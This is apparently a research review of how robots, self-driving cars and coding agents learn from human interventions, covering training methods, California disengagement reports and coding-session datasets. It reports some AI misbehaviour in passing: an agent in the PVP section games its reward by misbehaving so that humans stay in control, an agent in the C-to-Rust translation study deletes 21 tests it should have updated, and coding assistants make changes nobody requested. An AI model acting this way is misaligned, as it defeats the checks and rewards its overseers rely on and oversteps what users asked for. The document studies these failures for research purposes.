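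The system has to estimate differences in Q, because nobody gives it the values. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that people choose actions with a probability proportional to e^Q, so the difference in Q between two actions equals the difference in their log probabilities. The policy network, which stands in for the human's policy during training, can supply those probabilities. Suppose a supervisor is 20 times as likely to choose their own action as the one they expect from the robot. The difference in Q is then ln 20, or about 3. The chance of an intervention is Φ(3 − c), which is about 98 percent if c is 1, 50 percent if c is 3, and 2 percent if c is 5. The absence of an intervention is therefore strong evidence of good behaviour when intervening is easy (low c), and almost no evidence when it is hard.

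MILE trains a policy together with a second network, the mental model, which predicts what the supervisor expects the robot to do. The loss has two parts. The first measures how badly the two networks predict whether the supervisor intervened at each step, and the second is an ordinary imitation loss on the supervisor's actions. When the supervisor doesn't intervene, the first part pushes the policy to rate the robot's expected action nearly as highly as the action the supervisor would take. After training, the robot uses only the policy.

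MILE reached 80 percent success on a real robot arm that had to put an octagonal block through a matching hole, after four rounds of three runs each. The imitation methods tested alongside it hardly improved, and RLIF was not included. In simulation, MILE came first or tied for first on four tasks, but the simulated supervisors used MILE's own formula to decide when to step in, which favoured it. A study with ten people is better evidence for the formula, which predicted their interventions more accurately than a neural network trained on the earlier rounds, though only on the block task.

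Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their model is based only on the current situation, whereas people often wait to see whether a robot will recover. MILE would therefore treat the lack of intervention at step 12 of the coding run as evidence for the false assumption.

### Preferring the human's action to the agent's

While a person has control, the agent's network can go on proposing actions that never reach the car. Each step of a takeover then yields a pair, consisting of what the human did and what the agent would have done in the same situation. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, train an action-value function on these pairs, with a target of +1 for the human's action and −1 for the agent's:

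loss = (Q(s, human action) − 1)² + (Q(s, agent action) + 1)²

PVP does not label agent steps outside the takeovers. It spreads the values to those steps with the same kind of update as in RLIF, using a reward of 0 everywhere. Without this update, success in a driving simulator fell from 86 to 22 percent.

Peng and colleagues tried the seemingly simpler approach of giving the human's steps a reward of +1, but the agent learned to misbehave constantly because this kept the human in control and the rewards coming. They could not offset this with a reward of −1 for the agent's proposals, because nobody carried those out, so the log has no next situation from which to calculate their value.

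Setting values directly removes the reward for each human step, but the method's formula still spreads the +1 back to earlier steps. In the coding run, step 21 leads to the user's repair, which has a value of 1. The target for step 21 is therefore γ × 1, and even the false assumption at step 12 gets a positive value if this run is the only evidence. The method assigns the −1 to the actions the agent would have taken at steps 22 to 24. This probably matters less in driving, because the car's situation at a takeover closely resembles its situation a moment earlier, and the network is likely to apply the low value there too.

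PVP reached its 86 percent after 40,000 steps in the simulator, with a human in control for 14,600 of them. Intervention Weighted Regression reached 47 percent and HG-DAgger 5 percent, each with more than twice as much human data. TD3, the reinforcement-learning algorithm PVP builds on, reached 70 percent after a million steps with a hand-written reward. All four scores are for the best checkpoint.

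Peng and colleagues also found that the agent's behaviour affected how well people could correct it. When they added randomness to the policy, the car jittered and supervisors struggled to react to its sudden swerves. The success rate in a second simulator fell from 73 to 20 percent.

Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, add an imitation term to PVP and train real robots from scratch. Each training session took less than 15 minutes, including about seven minutes of supervision. In a corridor, the trained robot got past a moving pedestrian in 90 percent of trials, compared with 45 percent for a robot trained by plain imitation on a similar amount of human data. They did not test other intervention methods on the real robots.

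Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, apply the same pairs to situations that have not happened yet. Their method, PPL, predicts where the car would be over the next ten steps, or one second, if the agent kept repeating its current action. The supervisor sees this path as dots on the screen and takes over if it ends in a crash. PPL then treats the human's action as better than the agent's, both in the current situation and in each of the first L predicted ones. For each pair, the loss is:

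−log σ(β log π(human action | s) − β log π(agent action | s))

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant set to 0.1. The loss falls as the policy makes the human's action more probable relative to the agent's. A second term trains the policy to copy the human's actions in the usual way. While EIL's window covers what the agent did before the takeover, PPL's covers what it was about to do, so the car can learn about dangers that the supervisor kept it from reaching.

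If L is too small, the pairs cover few of the dangerous situations, but if it is too large, PPL favors the human's steering at points where that steering no longer fits the road. Cai and colleagues prove a bound on the policy's shortfall that includes both errors. In their driving simulator, an L of four steps worked best.

With a real person supervising 10,000 steps in that simulator, PPL succeeded in 76 percent of test drives and needed the person for 2,900 steps. PVP succeeded in 46 percent with 4,900 human steps, Intervention Weighted Regression in 23 percent and EIL in 1 percent. PVP had a quarter of the steps it had in its own test, which probably explains most of the gap between its 46 percent here and its 86 percent there. EIL originally chose among 64 fixed manoeuvres, so it may have been poorly suited to continuous steering and acceleration. With a simulated expert, removing the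 preferences from PPL cut its success from 81 to 42 percent. Cai and colleagues ran all their experiments in simulation, and they assume an expert who always knows the best action.

### Corrections beside a task reward

None of these methods requires a measure of whether the task succeeded. HIL-SERL, the system in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024), uses such a measure alongside human corrections. The robot practises by reinforcement learning with a reward for the task, and an operator takes over when it needs help. All steps go into a replay buffer, a store of past experience used for training. The human's steps also go into a second buffer with the original demonstrations. Each training batch draws from both buffers, so the corrections come up more often than they otherwise would.

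In this arrangement, the robot isn't penalized when the operator stops it. The corrections mainly lead it to rewards it would rarely find by itself. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a closely related system without any help on two tasks, moving a ring and folding a towel, and it never succeeded at either. They also ran HIL-SERL on five tasks, where it averaged 84 percent success, but the operator had control for 54 percent of the training steps.

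UniIntervene++ keeps HIL-SERL's learning method and automates most of the operator's work. A second learner, the scheduler, chooses what controls the arm for the next stretch of the run: a controller that steers the arm back towards a successful demonstration, a scripted plan based on the objects' estimated positions, or the policy itself. The scheduler receives the task reward, minus a penalty for calling on help and another for long stretches. It therefore learns when to intervene from whether intervening raises its reward, and needs no record of when people intervened. The system periodically makes the policy work alone, so that the scheduler does not keep helping a policy that no longer needs it.

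Average success rose to 90 percent, and the human's share of control fell to 0.77 percent. Counting the automatic helpers, however, the robot had assistance for 56 percent of the training steps, about as much as HIL-SERL's operator provided. Much of the success also came from the quality of the helpers. When Lin and colleagues removed the scripted plan, the policy failed completely on both tasks used for this test. Replacing the learned scheduler with one that chose among the three controllers at fixed odds had a smaller effect, lowering success from 88 to 75 percent on ring transfers and from 85 to 80 percent on towel folds.

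### What each method requires of the supervisor

The last column of the table shows how each method would treat the false assumption at step 12 of the coding run. For the last two methods, the example includes a reward for finishing the job.

| Method | What it uses from the log | What it assumes about the human | The false assumption at step 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIL | Silence, the steps before a takeover, and human actions | Steps in as soon as behaviour stops being good enough | Penalised with the rest of the 15-step window |
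| RLIF | The moment of the takeover, with all actions as experience | Intervenes more often when the agent's action is worse, but need not act well | Reward of 0, with blame emerging from comparison with other runs |
| MILE | Whether the person intervened at each step, and human actions | Weighs the expected benefit against the effort, looking only at the current situation | Counted as tolerable |
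| PVP | Human actions paired with the agent's proposals | Stays attentive and always shows the desired action | No penalty |
| PPL | The same pairs, extended to predicted situations | Knows the best action, which stays right for the next few steps | No label |
| HIL-SERL | Human actions and the task reward | Can guide the agent to success | Credited with the final success |
| UniIntervene++ | The task reward earned under each controller | Is available to prevent accidents | Credited with the final success |

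## Disengagement records from automated driving

Each of these methods assumes something about why a supervisor steps in. Driving records offer a way to check these assumptions, because for more than a decade California required companies testing self-driving cars to report takeovers and explain them in writing. In these reports, a disengagement is a switch from automated to human control, whether the driver or the car started it.

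### What companies had to report

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has collected these reports since 2014. For cars with a test driver, the rule as it stood in 2024, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, covered cases where the car or its operators detected a failure of the technology, or where safe operation required the driver to take control immediately. It did not cover routine takeovers, such as a driver taking the wheel to park at the end of a shift.

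Companies reported disengagements once a year on a form called *Annual Report of Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement* (California DMV, 2020). The form has one row per event, with the date, the vehicle, the type of road, who initiated the disengagement (the system, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger) and a plain-language description of the cause. A second table lists the miles each car drove autonomously each month.

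Nobody could train a policy on these rows because they leave out what the car did before the takeover, what the driver did after it, and the handback. They also give the date of the event but not the time. They are useful mainly as evidence of why people take over.

The latest annual release, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (California DMV, 2026), covers December 2024 to November 2025. The total is about twice the previous year's 4.5 million miles (*Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders*, California DMV, 2025).

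### What changed in 2026

New regulations abolished disengagement reports on April 28, 2026. A company must now report a test driver's takeover only if the driver was responding to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of driving, such as steering, controlling speed and responding to traffic. The California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a draft of the regulations, defines the failure as a malfunction in the automated system or elsewhere in the vehicle that prevents the system from doing this work reliably.

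The California DMV's adopted text requires each disengagement record to include the date, time, coordinates and a cause from a fixed list, which includes software and hardware issues, weather and the actions of other road users. Companies have filed monthly since August 26, according to the DMV's memo *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026).

In its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the change, the DMV agreed with companies that disengagements often happen for discretionary or routine reasons that do not indicate a failure. It also described the old rule as covering any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary and routine ones. That description is broader than the old text and conflicts with the DMV's earlier explanation, quoted in Waymo's *Report on Autonomous Mode Disengagements* (2016), that the definition was meant to keep companies from reporting "each common or routine disengagement".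 Since the DMV itself described the rule in two ways, companies probably also differed in how they read it.

The new records are in some respects better for learning from takeovers. They give a precise time and place, and the California DMV can ask for data from up to 30 seconds before the event, including steering and braking commands, distances to other vehicles and camera footage, which is roughly what a trainer would need. But the new rule may leave out many of the takeovers that are most useful for training a driving policy, those where the driver steps in because a car in perfect working order made a bad decision, such as merging at the wrong moment. Whether the company must report these depends on whether a bad decision counts as a malfunction.

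The regulations also cover some cars already in public use, which the old reports excluded. Manufacturers of Level 3 cars, which drive themselves but need a person ready to take over, must now report every quarter when that person took over because of a system failure. Companies testing cars must also report hard braking by the automated system on faster roads, which, unlike a takeover, doesn't depend on a driver's opinion. Hard braking is defined as a loss of at least 3 metres per second at a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second.

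### Why drivers take over

Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, described its takeovers in unusual detail in the 2016 report. Its cars switched out of autonomous mode many thousands of times over 635,868 miles in California, but Waymo counted only 124 of these as reportable, a few percent at most. Waymo told its drivers to take control if they had any doubt about safety, or to make the ride more comfortable or help traffic flow.

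These reasons imply different things about the car's driving, and the two rules treat them differently.

| Why control changed hands | Reportable under the old rule | Reportable under the 2026 rule | Evidence about the car's driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car detected a fault, such as a broken wire | Yes | Yes, if the driver took over in response | Little, since the driving may have been fine |
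| The driver judged a manoeuvre unsafe | Yes, if safety required a takeover | Only if a malfunction was behind it | Strong evidence against the recent actions |
| The driver was being cautious | Depended on the company's reading | No | Weak |
| The driver wanted a smoother ride | No | No | About comfort, not safety |
| The takeover was part of a planned test | Only if it met the definition | No, without a system failure | None |

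Waymo sorted its 124 reportable events by cause:

| Cause | Events | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Software discrepancy | 51 | 41 |
| Unwanted manoeuvre | 30 | 24 |
| Perception discrepancy | 20 | 16 |
| Another road user behaving recklessly | 10 | 8 |
| Wrong prediction of another road user | 6 | 5 |
| Construction, emergency vehicles, debris or weather | 7 | 6 |

Unwanted manoeuvres, perception errors and wrong predictions, the causes most clearly related to the car's perception and decisions, account for 45 percent of the disengagements. "Software discrepancy" is harder to interpret because Waymo used it both when the car detected a failure and when the driver chose to step in. In the ten cases of reckless road users, the car may have done nothing wrong.

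The rule at that time also required companies to report whether each disengagement resulted from a planned test. Waymo replied that all of them occurred during planned testing, which is true of any test drive and doesn't show whether a particular takeover was planned. By 2024 the rule no longer required this.

Researchers have tried to sort the reports on a larger scale. Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2021), in *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline*, used pre-trained language models to extract causes and effects from the reports released between 2014 and 2020. Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, used an algorithm to group similar descriptions in the 2023 reports, then assigned a cause to each group by hand. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) cites another study that divided disengagements into active and passive,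 then looked for the root causes of each.

All this work relies on the companies' wording. If a company describes a driver's caution as a perception problem, a language model will classify it as one. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that the DMV data cannot identify the underlying cause of a failure, though the test car's logs could.

*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) compared disengagement reports from 2015 to 2019 with crash reports and found 41 disengagements followed by a crash. The researchers had to devise their own categories for the causes because the DMV did not require uniform terms. They attributed none of the 41 to a problem with the vehicle's perception, hardware or software. Such problems could still be dangerous, since a fault that the driver corrected in time would not appear among the crashes. The researchers also found that some disengagements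 in the crash reports were missing from the disengagement reports, and they could not always tell whether the driver or the car had started the disengagement.

### Why companies' rates are not comparable

The usual summary of these reports is the number of miles a company's cars drive per disengagement. In *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go…*, the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog calculated this figure from the latest data. Nuro had 244 disengagements, or one every 646 miles. Waymo had 174, one every 19,234 miles, and Zoox had 20, one every 60,682 miles. The group used the figures to argue that Nuro's cars were not ready for a public service.

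On this measure, Zoox does three times as well as Waymo and 94 times as well as Nuro. But the California DMV states that the reports are not designed for comparing companies, and there are several reasons to agree.

The disengagement rate depends on what a company tells its drivers. Waymo wrote in 2016 that its aim in testing was to gather data safely, not to minimise disengagements, so it set its thresholds conservatively. A company that wanted a lower rate could tell its drivers to wait longer before taking over. Companies also differ in which takeovers they count (Robohub, *What do California disengagement reports tell us?*, 2019). The 2026 rule requires companies to report system failures regardless of what their simulations predict would have happened, so they cannot use those predictions to leave failures out.

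Disengagement rates also depend on the route. Most of Waymo's miles in the 2016 report were on the suburban streets of Mountain View and nearby towns, where a car meets fewer difficult situations than in a city centre. The old reports also excluded private roads, other states and any service running under a deployment permit. A company's test record would therefore get worse if it moved the routes its cars handled best into public service.

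Small counts make the comparison even less certain. If Zoox's 20 disengagements happened independently and at a constant rate, the 95 percent interval for that rate runs from one every 39,000 miles to one every 99,000. Claims Journal (2020) reported that by 2020 some leading companies were questioning the value of the data.

Even one company's disengagement rate can change without any change in its cars. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* points out that drivers may intervene less as they come to trust the vehicle. The overall rate can also exaggerate improvements in driving. Waymo's fell from 0.80 to 0.20 per thousand miles in the year to November 2016, but nearly all of that drop came from failures the car detected, which fell from 0.64 to 0.07. Takeovers that the driver judged necessary for safety fell only from 0.16 to 0.13.

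These differences would also affect training. If a trainer pooled logs from a fleet with cautious instructions and a fleet with permissive ones, the same approach to a junction could count as an error in one log and as acceptable in the other. Differences between individual drivers would add to the inconsistency.

### How long drivers take

In 2016 the rule also required companies to report how long the driver took to assume control after an alert about a technology failure. Waymo's average was 0.90 seconds, and in the vast majority of cases the driver took a second or less. The times it lists include one of 1.7 seconds and some as short as 0.1 seconds. A person can't hear an alert and respond to it in a tenth of a second, so in those cases the driver had probably already started to take over.

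These were trained test drivers whose job was to watch the road, and the car alerted them with a distinct sound and visual signal. An ordinary driver who was looking at a phone, or whose car gave a fainter warning, would presumably take longer to respond. By 2024 the rule no longer required reports to include the takeover time.

The 0.90 seconds also doesn't measure the intervention lag that a trainer needs, because it starts when the car sounds an alert. A driver who takes over after a bad manoeuvre gets no alert and has to notice the problem, decide that the car isn't going to correct it and then act. Waymo therefore reported no time for driver-initiated takeovers, the cases in which a trainer would most want to know how far back the error began.

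### Replaying what would have happened

A takeover changes what happens next, so the outcome can't show whether the takeover was necessary. If the driver brakes and there is no collision, the car may have been about to hit someone or about to brake by itself. The log looks the same in both cases. A trainer wants to compare the chance of a bad outcome with and without the takeover, but each drive provides evidence about only one of the two.

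According to Waymo's 2016 report, when a test driver took control, the system recorded the circumstances leading up to the takeover and flagged them for review, and the driver could add comments. Engineers replayed the event in a simulator that predicted what the car would have done if the driver had not taken over, and how nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians would have moved. The simulator could also generate thousands of variations in which these road users moved at slightly different times, speeds and angles. Engineers used the results to decide which events mattered for safety, changed the software where necessary, and tested the changes in simulation and on the road before sending them to the whole fleet.

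The report describes engineers improving software and gives no procedure for turning a takeover into a training label, but the same steps would suit a learned policy. The saved clip covers the period before the intervention, and the replay gives an estimate of whether the car's actions in that period were bad. The trainer can then penalise those actions, keep them or replace them with better ones.

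Available figures suggest that replay could change a large share of the labels. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* reports that simulations by Google and Waymo suggested about 1 in 5 reported manual disengagements would have ended in a collision without the driver. If a trainer labelled 100 such takeovers as avoided collisions, about 80 of the labels would be wrong. The car's behaviour in those 80 cases was not necessarily good, since some would still have involved a near miss or a traffic violation. The company had already judged these takeovers reportable, so the share that prevented a collision was presumably much smaller among all takeovers.

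Replay is also only as reliable as the simulator's model of people once the simulated car departs from the real one's path. Engineers can run the car's actual software again, but from that point the simulator has to generate what the car's sensors would have detected and how everyone else would have behaved. A pedestrian who stepped back because the real car braked might have kept walking in front of a car that did not brake, or might have stepped back anyway.

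### A cautious takeover labelled as an error

A sound decision by a self-driving car can end up as a training error. In an invented example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second comes up behind a cyclist riding at 4 metres per second. When the gap is 30 metres, the car starts to brake gently, at 1.5 metres per second squared. At that rate it will match the cyclist's speed after four seconds and settle 18 metres behind.

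Two seconds into this manoeuvre, the cyclist glances over one shoulder. The test driver, unsure whether the car has noticed the cyclist, takes over and brakes twice as hard. As a result, the car settles 19.5 metres behind the cyclist instead of 18, which would already have been a large gap.

If the log records ten steps a second, EIL's 15-step window would label the last second and a half of gentle braking as unacceptable. RLIF would give the last of those steps a reward of −1. HG-DAgger would discard the gentle braking and teach the policy to copy the driver's harder braking. If drivers often take over in this situation, any of these methods could make the car brake too early or too hard behind cyclists. This would make the ride less safe as well as less comfortable, because a car that brakes hard without need is more likely to be hit from behind. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing*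 cites an analysis of California crash reports in which rear-end collisions were the most frequent type.

In a replay without the takeover, the car completes its gentle braking and stays at least 18 metres from the cyclist. A trainer could then try a harsher variation in which the cyclist stops instantly when the driver took over, with the car 21 metres away and moving at 7 metres per second. If the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it stops after 8.4 metres, more than 12 metres from the cyclist. On this evidence, the trainer should remove the penalty and keep the gentle braking as acceptable behaviour.

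The driver's takeover was still reasonable, since they had to decide without seeing the car's plan. Under the old rule, one company might have reported it as a safety takeover, while another might have considered it precautionary and left it out. Under the 2026 rule, it isn't reportable because no system failed.

The replay could also wrongly suggest that the driver didn't need to intervene. Suppose the driver braked because a child was about to run out from behind a parked van, and the car's sensors missed the child. The simulator would build the street from the sensor data, so the child would be missing from it. The simulated car would pass the van safely, and the trainer would remove a penalty that should have stayed. The driver's comments might be the only evidence that the child was there.

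## How users interrupt and correct software agents

California's disengagement reports included a reason for each takeover but not what the car had been doing. By contrast, the logs of coding and web agents usually contain all of the agent's actions and the user's messages, but users seldom explain why they stepped in, and some of what they do next happens outside the log.

### What each event shows

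| Event | What the log shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hard stop | The step at which the user halted the agent | Whether the agent was wrong, and since when |
| Refused action | The exact action the user would not allow | Whether the action was wrong, risky or just too early |
| Typed correction | What the user wants instead | Whether the user had asked for it before |
| Rejection | That the user does not want the result | What is wrong with it |
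| Failure report | A symptom, such as an error message | Which step caused it |
| Manual edit | The user's own version | Whether it repairs a mistake or suits a taste |
| Revert | The earlier state the user returned to | Which of the undone steps was bad |
| Abandoned session | The agent's last action before the user left | Whether the user gave up or had what they needed |

The messages around an intervention can fill in some of the last column. In one session from SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions, a user asked for a change to a README file and the agent began running installation commands. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word. The stop alone could have meant many things, but the repeated request shows that the agent had left the task and the user had not changed their mind.

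In another session, the agent said it had fixed a feature, and the user replied with a screenshot showing it was still broken. Baumann and colleagues do not collect images, so anyone training a model on their data would not have the screenshot.

Some products let users attach a correction to the part they want changed. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes an annotation mode in which the user selects part of a web page, comments on it and asks ChatGPT to address the comment. A log of these comments would show exactly what the user wanted changed, but not which of the agent's steps produced it. A comment could also be a new request rather than a correction.

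### SWE-chat

Developers contribute to SWE-chat by installing a logging tool from the company Entire and publishing the logs alongside their code. The September 2026 version contains nearly 18,000 sessions from 589 users and 707 repositories, with more than 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls (single agent actions such as reading a file or running a command). Baumann and colleagues count interventions per turn, which is everything the agent does between a user's prompt and the end of its response. The median turn takes about 20 seconds, but one in a thousand lasts 55 minutes or more.

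In the Claude Code sessions, which make up 69 percent of the data, users interrupted the agent in about 4.5 percent of turns, and in about 46 percent they pushed back after it had finished. The agent stopped to ask a clarifying question in about 3 percent. Training data from these sessions would therefore contain about ten typed objections for every interruption. Most of these objections come from sessions that go reasonably well. A language model rated each session's success from 0 to 100, and 87.5 percent scored at least 50.

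The pushback figure also depends on a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, which Baumann and colleagues used to label each prompt as a correction, a rejection, a failure report or no pushback, based on the prompt and the conversation before it. Two of the researchers independently labelled 90 prompts to test whether people could apply these labels consistently. They chose the same label for 80 prompts, a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They agreed on whether a prompt was pushback at all in 85 cases, a kappa of 0.89.

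The model was less reliable than the people. On 100 prompts for which the two researchers had settled on the right label, it chose that label for 67 and correctly distinguished pushback from no pushback for 79. GPT-5.4 scored somewhat higher, at 74 and 83, but would have cost much more to run on the whole dataset. If the smaller model's errors were all false positives or all false negatives, the true pushback rate could be as low as 25 percent or as high as 67. Some of the errors presumably cancel out, so 46 percent is a usable rough figure. Training, however, uses each label individually, and about one in five would be wrong about whether the user pushed back.

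The definition of pushback also includes changes of requirements. The model's instructions give "on second thought, skip the tests" as an example of a correction, so an agent that did exactly what the user asked can receive the same label as one that edited the wrong file. The 46 percent therefore measures how often users redirect the agent, not how often it makes a mistake.

Many hard stops come at the end of Claude Code's planning mode, in which the agent works out what to do before it changes any code. The tool call that ends this mode accounts for 0.1 percent of all tool calls but 14.7 percent of the last calls before a hard stop. Baumann and colleagues conclude that users often redirect the agent after seeing its plan and before it acts. In some of these cases, the user is probably just declining the plan. A method that penalised the steps before each stop would penalise the agent for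 presenting a plan, and for the reading and searching behind it, even though this is when an objection is least disruptive.

Of the lines the agents wrote, 59 percent survived into a commit (a saved version of the code), up from 44 percent in the April version of the dataset. Users deleted about 30 percent, and either the agent or the user overwrote the rest. The comparison covers the 48 percent of sessions in which Baumann and colleagues could match lines to commits unambiguously. In 92 of 100 deletions they checked by hand, the deleted code did not come back in any form.

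Code can survive even when it is flawed. In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99 percent of the committed lines, often called vibe coding, 65 percent of its output survived, compared with 56 percent where the user wrote more of the code. Baumann and colleagues note that the agent may have done better work in the vibe-coded sessions, or the users may have checked it less. Less checking is at least plausible, because an automatic scanner flagged about three times as many new security flaws per line in the vibe-coded commits. Treating every surviving line as approved would train the agent to reproduce some of those flaws.

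The sample is also unusual because it consists of early adopters working on public code, and 16 percent of the sessions come from Entire's own repository. The runs with the clearest evidence of failure are the most likely to be missing, because a user who throws away everything the agent did may never make a commit, and sessions without a commit do not reach the dataset. Baumann and colleagues estimate that if a fifth of all sessions had ended this way and deserved a score of zero, the average success rating would fall from 73 to 59.

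### Why users step in

Users may step in because the agent made a mistake, because they never told it about a preference, because they changed their minds, or because the agent lacks access to something. Of these reasons, only a mistake is clearly grounds for penalizing the agent.

In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied the mistakes of a coding assistant that thousands of developers use at Meta. They read hundreds of runs that users had marked with a "Dislike" button and sorted the problems into categories. They then had a language model look for the same problems in 42,920 ordinary runs from a five-week period. It found at least one in 29 percent of the runs.

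| Problem | Share of runs (%) |
|---|---|
| Did not follow instructions | 16.0 |
| Repeatedly failed to use a tool correctly | 14.0 |
| Made changes the user had not requested | 6.6 |
| Got stuck in a loop | 5.2 |

The shares add up to more than 29 percent because some runs had several problems. They count mistakes whether or not a user intervened. The categories were built from disliked runs, so they are likely to miss interventions unrelated to mistakes.

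The mix of mistakes varies by model. When Nanda and colleagues compared two models from Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 failed to follow instructions in 13 percent of runs, compared with 19 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Opus got stuck in loops in 3.6 percent of runs, compared with 2.2 percent for Sonnet. Interventions logged with one model may therefore concern mistakes that its successor makes less often, and include few examples of those the successor makes more often.

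*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 20,574 coding sessions, 28 percent of them from SWE-chat. A language model identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done, then assigned one or more causes to each. In 36 percent of the episodes, the agent had failed to follow a clear instruction. In 15 percent, the instruction was ambiguous or incomplete. Other causes included acting before reading enough of the project, at 11 percent, and doing more than the user had asked, at 9 percent. In 27 percent, the cause was unclear from the log.

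The sales report from the earlier example shows how hard it can be to separate these causes. The user never mentioned that the shop stored local time, so the instruction was incomplete. But the agent could have checked the database before writing any code, so it also acted too early. Two members of Tang's team independently labelled 100 episodes and chose the same causes for only 65, a lower rate of agreement than for anything else they labelled.

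Preferences about appearance are especially hard to state in advance. This may be why SWE-chat users pushed back on 74 percent of prompts about the front end, the part of a program that people see and click on.

It is difficult to say how often users change their minds. Baumann and colleagues had a language model classify SWE-chat users by their behaviour over a whole session. It labelled the user a "mind changer", someone who redirects the goal midway, in 4.6 percent of vibe-coding sessions and 8 percent of other sessions. These figures would not capture smaller changes of mind. When a user does change the goal, penalising the agent's earlier steps would teach it that doing what the user asked was wrong.

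A much smaller study has the advantage that the person who intervened also helped to classify the reasons. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026), a team of AI agents translated six programs from C into Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. Each translation took 28 to 90 hours and needed 1 to 11 human interventions of about five minutes each. The human gave guidance only in words and never edited the code.

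| Reason for the intervention | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying the task | 10 | Success meant passing every test, not just some |
| Clarifying how to work | 7 | Keep going for as long as there is progress |
| Correcting misbehaviour | 6 | An agent had removed 21 tests it was supposed to update |
| Making a design decision | 3 | Which unsafe system functions to leave out |
| Fixing a system problem | 3 | An agent had timed out |

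By this count, 23 of the 29 interventions (79 percent) were not responses to misbehaviour. That figure is probably too high, because an agent that has to be told that all the tests must pass has arguably made a mistake, even if the instructions could have been clearer. Wang and colleagues attribute every intervention except the design decisions to limits in their prompts and control logic, which they could in principle fix. On that reading, only 3 interventions (about 10 percent) required a choice that was the human's to make.

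Other estimates are closer to the lower figure. Tang and colleagues traced 15 percent of their episodes to the user's instructions. In 12 percent of the Claude Code interruptions that Anthropic analyzed, the user had enough help to continue alone or had changed the requirements.

The 79 percent also reflects how the translation system worked. Its agents asked for help 125 times, and another agent standing in for the user handled 96 of those requests. The other 29 reached the human, who was one of the researchers and knew the system well. Automatic checks had already caught many of the ordinary mistakes, so a larger share of what was left concerned the task itself.

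Wink, a system that Nanda and colleagues built at Meta, uses a second model to check an assistant's runs at intervals. When this model detects a problem, it adds corrective instructions that the user does not see. In a 15-day trial on half of the assistant's traffic, engineers intervened significantly less often per session. If Wink mainly prevents interventions over mistakes, a larger share of the remaining ones will be about preferences and changes of plan. Anyone training on these runs would also have to separate Wink's hidden instructions from the user's messages.

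Corrections are informative about an agent's quality when averaged over many sessions. *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark that turns real coding sessions into repeatable tasks with a simulated user, found that agents that needed more correction strongly tended to perform worse. The simulated user cannot interrupt the agent during a turn or edit files. The benchmark also works best on tasks with clearly defined goals, so unstated preferences and changes of mind probably matter less in it than in ordinary use.

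### Work outside the log

Tang and colleagues could see how only 9 percent of episodes ended. The developer took over in 5.5 percent of those, or about 83 episodes. The researchers could count a takeover only if the developer mentioned it in a later prompt, so they missed cases where someone fixed the code in an editor without saying so.

These gaps affect some mistakes more than others. A developer whose instruction the agent has ignored is likely to complain in writing, while one who notices a small bug may just fix it. Tang and colleagues therefore expect their data to cover ignored instructions more completely than minor coding errors. A policy trained on these conversations could get better at following instructions but learn little about the small bugs that developers fix themselves. SWE-chat's commits include some of these fixes, but not the users' reasons for them.

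Some gaps in web agents' logs are deliberate, such as those during takeovers in Operator. According to *ChatGPT agent*, an OpenAI help page for the product that replaced Operator, the newer product also took no screenshots while the user controlled the browser. When the user handed back control, the agent tried to continue from where it had stopped, but it sometimes had to set up the run again or ask for another takeover. Someone training a model on these logs could compare the page before and after a takeover, but would have no record of the user's actions for the model to copy.

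OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent too, and its current documentation is less explicit. *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a browser that runs on a remote computer. When a site requires a login, the user fills in a secure form, and OpenAI states that the model cannot see the username or password and that the company does not store them. The user can also take over the whole browser, either when ChatGPT gets stuck and asks for help or whenever the user wants to. The help page does not specify whether OpenAI records what the user does during such a takeover. These takeovers would be particularly useful for training, since the human may be completing a step that the agent could not.

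Logs from agents that work in the user's own browser have a different gap. According to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, the company keeps no separate, complete record of actions in Chrome. It stores browser activity only when it becomes part of the context of Codex, its coding agent, for example as a screenshot or as text the agent has read. If the user changes a setting on a page by hand and the agent then reads the page, the log may contain the new setting without the action that produced it. Someone training on that log could easily credit the change to the agent.

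Privacy settings further limit the data available for training. For ChatGPT agent, individual users could turn off training on their conversations and screenshots, and OpenAI did not train on business customers' data by default. Data collected under these rules would contain relatively little office work, where mistakes may be serious and users may supervise the agent differently.

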